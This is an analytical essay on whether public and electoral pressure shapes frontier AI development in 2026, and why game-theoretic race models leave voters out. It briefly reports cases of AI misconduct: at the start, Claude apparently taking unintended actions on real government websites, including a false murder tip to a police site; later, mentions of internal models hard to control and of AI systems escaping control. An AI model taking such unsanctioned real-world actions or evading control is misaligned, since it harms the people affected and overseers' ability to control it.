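Some of the most revealing disclosures of 2026 concerned events that the state laws probably don't cover, since legislators had deaths and billion-dollar losses in mind. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. One model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government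 sites* (2026).

Developers would probably have published most of this even if voters had not pressed them to. Without that pressure, they would not have had a legal duty to keep publishing, though advocacy groups and a few determined legislators did more than voters to create that duty.

### Late buildings and late models

Residents have clearly slowed data centre construction. Platformer cites an analysis by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. The analysis found that opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and that the number of organised groups had doubled to 833.

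The $130 billion overstates what developers lost because it combines cancelled projects with delayed ones. After the election, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put around 30 per cent of the capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). If they are right, the effect on frontier models would come in two years' time, because the chips that train today's models are already running.

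Anthropic hasn't planned for a shortage of computing power. In November it amended its S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, and the new version listed $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, counted roughly $800 billion in the October version. The two totals may not cover quite the same contracts, but a company that expected voters to stop data center construction would be unlikely to commit to either amount.

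Most of the delays that Data Center Watch counted would not have happened without angry residents, who spoke out at hearings and campaigned locally long before the November ballot measures.

No state can block a model for being dangerous, so pressure on releases has come mainly from the federal executive. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in late February 2026, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. The Next Web's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that Commerce Department export controls could return. During a standoff between Anthropic and the administration in June, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research.

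Voters had little to do with this. The Pentagon clashed with a company that wanted to limit how the armed forces could use its models, so this pressure could even lead a developer to adopt fewer safeguards.

### Fines, power bills and promises

California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, or about $128,000 a minute. Auditors and compliance staff may well cost more than the fines, but not enough to change a research plan.

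Developers have accepted larger costs to placate people who live near data centres. In January 2026, OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy so that its sites wouldn't raise local electricity prices. The following month, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover price increases the centres cause for other customers.

These promises are the most persuasive examples of an anticipated reaction by frontier developers. They addressed higher bills, one of the public's most common complaints about data centres. Both companies made them months before most of the local votes, and no law required them to. The companies probably would not have made these promises if nobody had objected to higher bills. It is less clear how much the promises will cost and whether anyone will check that the companies keep them.

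### The November share fall

On November 5, two days after the elections, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, had its worst day since April 2025. The companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in market value. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributed the losses to fear of what Democrats would do about AI and data centres. KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market* pointed to the Democratic victory in the race for governor of Texas.

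| Company or index | Main connection to AI | Fall on November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Micro Devices | Designs chips | 17% |
| Nebius | Rents out computing power | 15% |
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing power | 10% |
| Nvidia | Designs chips | 9% |
| GE Vernova | Makes power equipment | 7.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | – | 5.5% |
| Microsoft | Runs data centres, sells AI software | 3.6% |
| Alphabet | Trains Google's Gemini models, runs data centres | 2.2% |

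*Figures from The Straits Times.*

Shares in companies that supply data centres fell much further than shares in Alphabet, which trains frontier models. If investors had mainly feared rules on training or releasing models, Alphabet should have done worse than the index. The comparison is rough, because Alphabet's advertising business gives it some protection and OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares that day, but it suggests that investors were worried about construction and hardly about frontier-model bills.

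There is decent evidence that politics contributed to the sell-off. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told The Straits Times that the lasting theme was a slower buildout, especially with Democrats winning so many governorships. NPR also notes that Tesla and SpaceX fell particularly sharply. Musk controls both and had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to elect Republicans, so investors had a reason to fear for them that didn't apply to other technology firms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also treats the sell-off as a response to the new Congress.

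But AI shares were already falling. After the day's fall, the Nasdaq Composite stood nearly 12 per cent below its October 6 record, so it had lost about 7 per cent before that day's trading began. CoreWeave and Nebius had by then lost around 40 per cent or more. Interest rates had risen in late summer, and investors doubted that smaller companies could keep borrowing or that larger ones would earn back what they had spent. Bloomberg had also reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects run by Nebius and other suppliers, which was bad news for those suppliers regardless of which party controlled Congress.

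The timing also makes it less clear that the election caused the fall. On November 4, when investors already knew that Democrats had won, shares in general rose at first, although data-centre stocks fell. Investors may have needed a day to consider how governors might affect building permits. Or shares may have been about to fall anyway, and people may have used the election to explain it. AI shares had also dropped on the day of the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025. Sherwood News' *AI trade down after Senate scraps ban on state regulation* gave the vote as a likely reason but acknowledged that there might be another.

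AI shares would probably have done badly that autumn even without the election, though perhaps not as badly on that Thursday. Lower share prices can make it harder for a frontier developer to raise money. Some analysts wondered whether the drop would delay Anthropic's share offering, which critics had petitioned against on safety grounds, as Combs (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*. The offering seems to have gone ahead within weeks. Anthropic's chief financial officer sold shares at about $90 each on November 27, according to Rao's *Form 4* (2026), the notice that executives file when they trade their own company's stock.

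### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's S-1 includes long warnings about politics, and the best-known ones concern politicians who dislike its support for regulation. The company wrote that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It listed possible investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas. The Next Web notes that it didn't name President Trump, who had mocked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "perfect little angel" in September. Anthropic also told investors it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

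Anthropic was warning that officials who disagreed with its position might harm the company, even though most Americans share that position. This is almost the opposite of voters punishing a company for being reckless.

Gizmodo described a CNBC report in August that Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering would present the backlash against AI and data centres as a "key risk factor". SpaceX's prospectus, for a public offering earlier in the year, had not focused on public sentiment. The contrast suggests that Anthropic's lawyers had come to see public opinion as a real business risk, although they may just have been more thorough than SpaceX's.

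The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that long lists are common. Companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so readers can infer little from a listed risk about how likely the company thinks it is. Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

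A developer that sells shares also has to please investors, who may want it to move faster. SAN suggests that analysts could mark Anthropic down as too slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model first. Anthropic's founders have limited shareholders' power to act on such complaints. Under the structure in Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. But shareholders can still sell, and Anthropic can't ignore its share price when it has nearly $900 billion of computing to pay for.

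### Concessions before a law

In the autumn of 2026, the companies began offering or requesting rules that went beyond those most of them faced. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

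The leading developers already had safety teams, so agreeing to them was a small concession. Agreeing to auditors was a bigger one, because Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. But the accord is voluntary, and in early December, before its deadline later that month, nobody could yet say how independent the auditors would be or what they would see.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Politico published the draft on October 16. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety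 backlash* (2026).

In November, Amodei proposed tougher rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

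If Amodei was reacting to anyone in politics, it was more likely to legislators who were already drafting frontier-model bills than to voters. Few voters have an opinion on how long a developer should wait before its best model helps to train the next, and a company trying to please them would talk about power bills, jobs and children. The companies may still have been anticipating voters' reactions, since they signed the accord five weeks before an election in which both parties had to answer for AI, and a voluntary audit might make a compulsory one seem unnecessary.

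Trump's adviser David Sacks gave a less flattering explanation, calling the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than start-ups. The October draft fits this explanation rather well, because it would have removed some state laws and left the government with a power it could hardly ever use.

The waiting period fits it less well. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A compulsory wait would therefore slow the work Anthropic is counting on. It would also slow competitors, which makes it easier to accept, and a company in the lead might not mind a rule that keeps it there.

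Sincere concern about the technology best explains the plan's subject. Amodei was warning about severe risks years before they became a campaign issue. He had also called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Employees were applying pressure too, and in July more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Losing those employees would hurt a developer sooner than failing to persuade voters would.

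Yet Anthropic won't slow down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but regards the rest of the plan as useless unless the whole industry joins. A sincere company could reason that way because a rival might overtake it, but a cynical company could too. Coordinating a slowdown without a law also carries legal risk. The Associated Press reported that subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders was an illegal agreement among competitors.

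Amodei would probably have proposed something similar without pressure from voters. The promise to rewrite the draft bill also seems to have been a response more to a small group of informed critics than to the public. Voters' influence on the accord is harder to judge. Officials and executives were both worried about what the new models could do, and that might have been enough to produce an agreement, but a president whose party was about to face an election had an extra reason to sign one publicly.

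### Models kept improving faster

On November 5, the day technology shares fell, the research group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the extra speed probably came from AI helping with the research.

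By then California's law had been in force for ten months, and Illinois and New York had passed theirs. The finding shows that a developer could accelerate sharply while complying with the toughest rules in the country and publicly asking for a slowdown. It doesn't show that anyone broke these laws, because none of them limits how fast a company may work.

METR's work also showed the limits of disclosure. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable fear, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. In its S-1, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only "after it has occurred" (quoted in Carpenter 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*). In an amended version on November 10, Anthropic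 said it had met its safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

Releases didn't slow either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 six days after the election. On November 18 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Developers might have moved faster if the public hadn't cared about AI, but nobody has produced evidence that a frontier model came out late because of voters.

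Developers have responded to public pressure by changing how their chatbots treat children. In September 2025, hours before parents were due to tell a Senate subcommittee how chatbots had harmed their children, OpenAI announced that it would build a system to estimate users' ages and restrict what teenagers could see. A family had sued the company over their son's suicide three weeks earlier, so the lawsuit may have influenced the decision as much as the hearing did. The change affected OpenAI's consumer product but not its development of more capable models.

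Developers have not released some of their strongest models, for reasons that seem to have little to do with elections. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to control in internal tests. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. But a company can still use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

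## How do strategic models of an AI race represent governments and the public?

Anthropic supports an industry-wide slowdown but won't slow down alone because a rival might overtake it. Researchers study this problem with race models, in which companies or states compete to build advanced AI first and trade off safety against speed. The models help researchers find which combinations of choices are stable, meaning that no player would do better by changing only its own choice (a Nash equilibrium), and what would make caution stable. They can't predict who will win.

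Voters hardly feature in strategic models of an AI race. Of fourteen models, strategy papers and exercises published between 2013 and 2026, none has voters or legislators among its main players. Three let ordinary people choose whether to trust or use an AI product. The early models are about developers, while most of the recent ones are about states and treat each state as a single decision-maker with one set of goals.

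### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that later work usually starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A successful team gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. When a rival succeeds, a team's payoff depends on how much the teams dislike each other.

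Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 1, no team knows its own or any rival's capability, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two teams will then choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50 per cent. With five teams, the risk is 80 per cent. If two teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, they take full precautions. More information makes the race more dangerous. When two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster can see each other's capability, the risk is 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

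The AI race model in "Racing to the Precipice" includes no government and no public. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between nations, but the model leaves out whoever would do these things.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added a simple form of regulation. In its model, developers can follow safety precautions, ignore them, or copy what a rival did in the previous round. Those who ignore precautions work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so developers tend to imitate others who are doing better instead of calculating the best strategy.

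In a short race where careless developers work 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback:

- Below 33 per cent, developers do better on average if they all ignore precautions, and they do ignore them.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads.
- Above 78 per cent, careful behaviour spreads without any regulation.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only when the risk is intermediate and could reduce social welfare when the risk is low. They measure social welfare as the average payoff in a population made up entirely of developers, so it leaves out everyone else whom a careless developer might harm. Regulation in this model is a fixed probability that a careless developer will be caught and earn nothing for that round. No one in the model sets that probability or is accountable for it.

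### Two states that can race or pause

Critics of a pause on superintelligence usually argue that a state would be foolish to stop, because its rival would win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out to test that argument. Their model has two states, each of which chooses once between racing and pausing. Five quantities determine the result:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading state's advantage. At zero the states are equal.
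- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a state gets nothing if its rival wins safely.
- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.
- The cost of losing control, C, measures how bad the catastrophe would be, in multiples of the value of winning safely.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much capability matters. The higher it is, the less a lead helps.

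A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here, s is the state's own safety level and r is its rival's. The first bracket applies if the state wins, in which case it gets 1 if its AI is safe and loses C if it isn't. The second applies if the rival wins, in which case the state gets 1 − W if the rival's AI is safe and loses C if it isn't.

If two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82 per cent of the time.

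When the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to 12 per cent. Pausing is better if C is at least about 1.59, meaning that losing control is at least 1.59 times as bad as winning safely is good. When the rival races, pausing cuts the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing is then better only if C is at least about 8.86.

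Putting three values of C into the formula shows how the game changes.

| One state's expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. When C is 3, each state does best by matching its rival, so neither has a reason to switch alone if both are pausing or both are racing. They call this Trust, because the states need to believe each other. When C is 10, which they call Safe Harmony, pausing is always better, though only slightly so against a racing rival.

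The fourth outcome, Subversion, occurs only when there is a gap between the states. If Δ is 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. For values of C between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the weaker state does. The weaker state races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. For equal states, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.76 and 2.16. Keeping σ at 0.1 and reducing W to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.81 and 5.9.

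The paper shows that racing isn't always in a state's interest. By its formula, a government that considers human extinction 100 times as bad as winning is good should pause even if its rival doesn't. No government has paused, perhaps because their leaders think the risk is much lower than 15 per cent. That figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

Pausing in the model is also closer to building superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety than to not building it. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, so one of them builds it even when both pause. A state deciding whether to accept a lasting ban would face different payoffs.

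### Polls as evidence of what a state believes

Roussel and colleagues discuss public opinion only after they have analysed their game. They treat the cost C as a fixed number in the model, then argue that states act on the cost they perceive and that this perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, government action and polls, such as a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

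The paper uses polls as evidence of how dangerous a state thinks AI is. Nobody votes in the model, and a government would lose nothing by ignoring the polls. The paper acknowledges that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy, but it doesn't model how concern might do so.

Some of the polling evidence is weak. The paper cites a Future of Life Institute finding that 64 per cent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and says a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. But Reuters reported that poll in May 2023, more than two years earlier. The result the paper gives from it is that 61 per cent thought AI posed risks to humanity, which people can believe without wanting a ban. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

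The evidence from governments has a bigger problem, which is that policy can change because the president does. One of the paper's main examples is President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In a model that treats each country as a single actor, the reversal would have to mean that the United States had suddenly become less worried about losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, noting that a ruling party is also playing a game to keep power, which may pull policy away from the nation's long-term interest.

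*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also uses polls as background. It opens with surveys in which many Americans say AI is moving too fast or might destroy humanity, and asks why nobody shuts AI down. It says the usual answer is that a rival would build it anyway.

### Other models of rival states

The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simpler model in which two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that reaches AGI first gains more, but if either accelerates, the model lowers both countries' payoffs to reflect the extra danger.

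As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the first country and 2 to the second, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 1.6, a fifth of the difference between coming first and second. If the shared cost is below 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is above 1.6, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too.

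In the RAND model, unlike the Roussel model, a country never benefits from holding back alone. This is because both countries suffer the shared loss as soon as either accelerates, even if the cautious one reaches AGI first. In the Roussel model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a cautious state can prevent a catastrophe by winning.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks an agreement. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is likely to take many rounds and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. This result assumes, however, that every future government will carry out the threat.

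The RAND model also assumes that companies follow their government's priorities. That doesn't describe the United States in 2026, where Anthropic's research sped up while its chief executive was asking the government for a law to slow it down. The report mentions the public once, in a list of possible extensions, suggesting that small accidents might cause a "public backlash" that stalls development and makes being first less valuable. A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also models a geopolitical race and suggests that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

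Other studies of state rivalry use different games but similar players. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman explicitly assume that states are rational and care above all about their own survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), State A is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and tries to convince State B that it won't abuse that advantage, so that State B has no reason to attack first. State A's willingness to hold back is part of its fixed character, which game theorists call its "type". In the United States, an election could change that willingness after the government has promised restraint but before it has the chance to break the promise.

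*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two competing economies, each of which wants the largest possible lead in capability. It concludes that both will cut safety work to the minimum. This follows almost directly from the assumption, because the payoff counts only the two sides' capabilities, and safety work slows an economy down without adding to its payoff.

The best-known strategy paper of this kind, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), doesn't use a formal model. It argues that any state bidding for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. It compares this to nuclear deterrence and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Its main actors are states, terrorists and AI systems that escape control.

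None of the section headings in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper mentions elections, legislatures or public opinion. The paper presents the public mainly as people whom governments must protect or keep calm. Its section on political stability covers inaccurate information and the effects of automation on workers. The paper also recommends building AI infrastructure far from population centres, presumably so that an attack on it would kill fewer people. It treats the location as a choice for governments, but in November 2026 voters in small Ohio towns were deciding whether to allow data centres.

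### Approval ratings and dice rolls

Scenarios and role-playing exercises can include more politics than equations can. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published in April 2025, follows a leading American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival. By July 2027 in the scenario, 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove. Many think AI is a plot by large technology companies to take their jobs.

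In this part of the story, the White House knows that AI is "deeply unpopular" but believes that slowing down would mean losing to China. It offers voters job training and unemployment insurance but gives them no influence over the technology. It points to the booming stock market and concentrates on the race. Competing American companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain, but the company already has the president's support.

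The timing helps the fictional president, because in the version where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, more than a year after the midterms and almost a year before the next presidential election. If progress took two years longer, a president with the same approval figures might behave differently.

Elections play a larger part in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which two teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two represent technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three organisers learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. A dice roll decided the US election every two turns, which represented four years. The organisers adjusted the odds for factors such as the state of the economy, unrest over unemployment and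 foreign interference.

These elections often disrupted American strategy. Each team could take only two policy actions a turn, and before an election the US team sometimes used its actions purely to keep its party in power. When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, trust and agreements with other countries usually suffered. The Chinese team, which had no elections, behaved more consistently and did more to reduce catastrophic risks.

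AI seldom decided the elections in the games, though it was a political issue from the first or second turn and election results had a large effect on AI legislation. It became the determining issue in a presidential election in only a few games, near the end. By then, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the technology was moving too fast for the public to keep up. The 2026 midterms looked similar, with AI in the news but most voters thinking about prices.

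The exercise is better evidence of what AI specialists expect than of what would happen. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States. Even American players had trouble switching from one party's president to the other's, so the damage done by Republican presidents may partly reflect how the players imagined them. The organisers had designed the game themselves, and they completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

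If the US team tried to nationalise a company, an organiser of the game could require an extra check to represent opposition in Congress. The designers tried additional teams in early versions and found that those without advanced AI research or the power to govern it had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. That was a reasonable argument for keeping the game small, but it might not apply to a team of voters who could remove the US team from office.

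### Models that give the public a choice

A few models do include ordinary people as players. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, describe three groups who learn by imitating whoever does best:

- Users either trust an AI system and adopt it, or refuse it.
- Developers either pay the extra cost of making the system safe or don't.
- Regulators either pay for proper enforcement or cut corners.

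In the basic version of the model, regulators always do better by cutting corners, because their funding depends on how many people use AI, not on how well they regulate it. Harsher punishment for unsafe developers doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has a reason to impose it.

Alalawi and colleagues modelled two remedies. In one, governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, which produces some safe development if the product isn't too risky for users. In the other, users know the regulator's reputation and refuse to adopt AI when that reputation is bad, so a regulator that neglects enforcement loses its funding. If that funding is worth four times the cost of enforcement, and leaving aside the costs and rewards of punishing offenders, the regulator is better off enforcing the rules once more than a quarter of users behave this way.

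This comes closer to political accountability than anything in the models of rival states, because the public can make an official worse off for doing a bad job. Two related papers use similar players. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play users, developers and regulators. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies repeated dealings between users and AI companies. It notes that earlier formal work focused on developers and regulators and treated users' trust as a single decision to adopt a product.

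| Main players | Works | Where the public appears |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Armstrong and colleagues; Han and colleagues | Nowhere |
| States or national economies | Roussel and colleagues; Abraham and colleagues; Root; *The Manhattan Trap*; *Demonstrating Restraint*; *Some Simple Economics of AGI*; Hendrycks and colleagues | Outside the game, if at all: in polls, as a possible backlash or as a source of instability |
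| States and companies | *AI 2027*; Gruetzemacher and colleagues | In approval ratings or dice-roll elections |
| Users and developers, with or without regulators | Alalawi and colleagues; *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*; *Trust or Check?* | As customers who choose whether to trust AI |

These fourteen works aren't a random sample, and a systematic search might find a race model with voters. But they include the model that most others build on and several of the most recent, so voters are at least rare in such models.

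Customers are a poor substitute for voters. The University of Southern California's survey found that most people who use AI every day still want more regulation. In a model that equates using AI with trusting its regulators, those daily users would count as satisfied. Such a model would also treat people who refuse AI as protected from it, because in the model by Alalawi and colleagues a person who doesn't adopt AI gets a payoff of zero, with no benefit and no harm. That may be fair for a faulty chatbot, but if a frontier model helped someone release a dangerous virus, people who had never used it would be just as exposed as its customers.

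## Why are voters left out of these models, and what changes if they are added?

Modellers have several decent reasons for leaving voters out of models of an AI race, but none justifies assuming that voters have no influence. The best is that a race might be over before the next election. With voters added to Roussel and colleagues' model of two rival states, electoral pressure can make the United States willing to pause jointly with its rival well before it can make the country pause alone. But voters who fear falling behind can also break a pause that would otherwise have held.

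### Keeping the model small

Modellers most readily give simplicity as their reason for leaving voters out. Roussel and colleagues list seven ways to extend their model, including "nested games", or contests inside each country such as a party's fight to keep the presidency. They warn that extra complexity can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. Abraham and colleagues wanted a "simple, mathematically neutral" model that policymakers could use to compare strategies, and they accept that it misses a lot about each country.

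Adding voters and state laws to these models probably wouldn't change the answer to whether the United States has raced since 2025. Frontier research sped up regardless of what voters told pollsters or what the states enacted, so a modeller who ignored both would have been right.

Leaving voters out matters more when the question is whether the United States would keep an agreement to stop. In the first half of 2026, the Justice Department was suing over one state's AI law while legislators in another state passed the country's strictest frontier-model law. A model that gives the United States a single set of goals can't describe both. A Chinese negotiator would also want to know who would be in charge in three years.

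Simplicity is also a weak reason for leaving voters out. Roussel and colleagues' model already has five quantities, and a basic treatment of voters would add only one more.

### A habit from nuclear strategy

Both papers trace their method to Cold War studies of arms races and deterrence by Thomas Schelling, Glenn Snyder and Robert Jervis. Nuclear strategists had some reason to treat a state as a unitary actor, one decision-maker with one set of goals, because a president could order a launch within minutes and without a vote. Building frontier AI, by contrast, takes years, and private companies do most of the work. They need land, electricity and permits from people who answer to local voters.

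Newer work also tends to leave voters out. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The editors' introduction mentions neither voters nor elections, and it generally uses "stability" to mean the absence of conflict between states. The public appears mainly as a possible victim of "mass subversion", in which small groups use AI to weaken social cohesion.

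One of the five papers is by James Fearon, a political scientist famous for a theory of how domestic audiences affect international crises. Yet his paper is about nuclear deterrence. He argues that artificial general intelligence wouldn't overturn it, because no state could test a disarming first strike in advance or be sure that its rival had no way to counter the strike.

The older tradition paid more attention to domestic politics than the AI models based on it do. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) quotes Schelling's observation that American negotiators gain a firm position when Congress has limited what they can concede. He also reports Snyder and Diesing's finding that top decision-makers were divided in half of the international crises they studied. Putnam complains that one branch of the research, which derived a state's interests entirely from the international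 system, was "a unitary-actor model run amok".

Treating a country as one actor may still work for a crisis that lasts a few days. It is a poor fit for the United States since 2025, because the president, Congress and the states have spent most of that time fighting over who may regulate AI.

### Who counts as a player

The designers of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising found that teams with neither advanced AI research nor authority over it rarely changed the outcome. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that other groups' actions and preferences matter, and that a larger exercise with many more actors would probably be worth running.

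Residents of a small Ohio town would fail the designers' test for a place in the game, but they have some control over computing power, which the game treats as vital. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams fought over computing power in most games, and that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it. The usual cause of these disruptions is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Residents who keep out a data centre also limit computing power, though on a much smaller scale. If the designers gave residents a turn, they might find that local opposition slowed the American teams a little and gave those teams a reason to spread out their data centres.

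Voters also decide who becomes the American president. The exercise settled elections by dice roll, and they still often disrupted American strategy, which is fairly good evidence that voters can matter without a team to represent them.

### Is AI too fast for elections?

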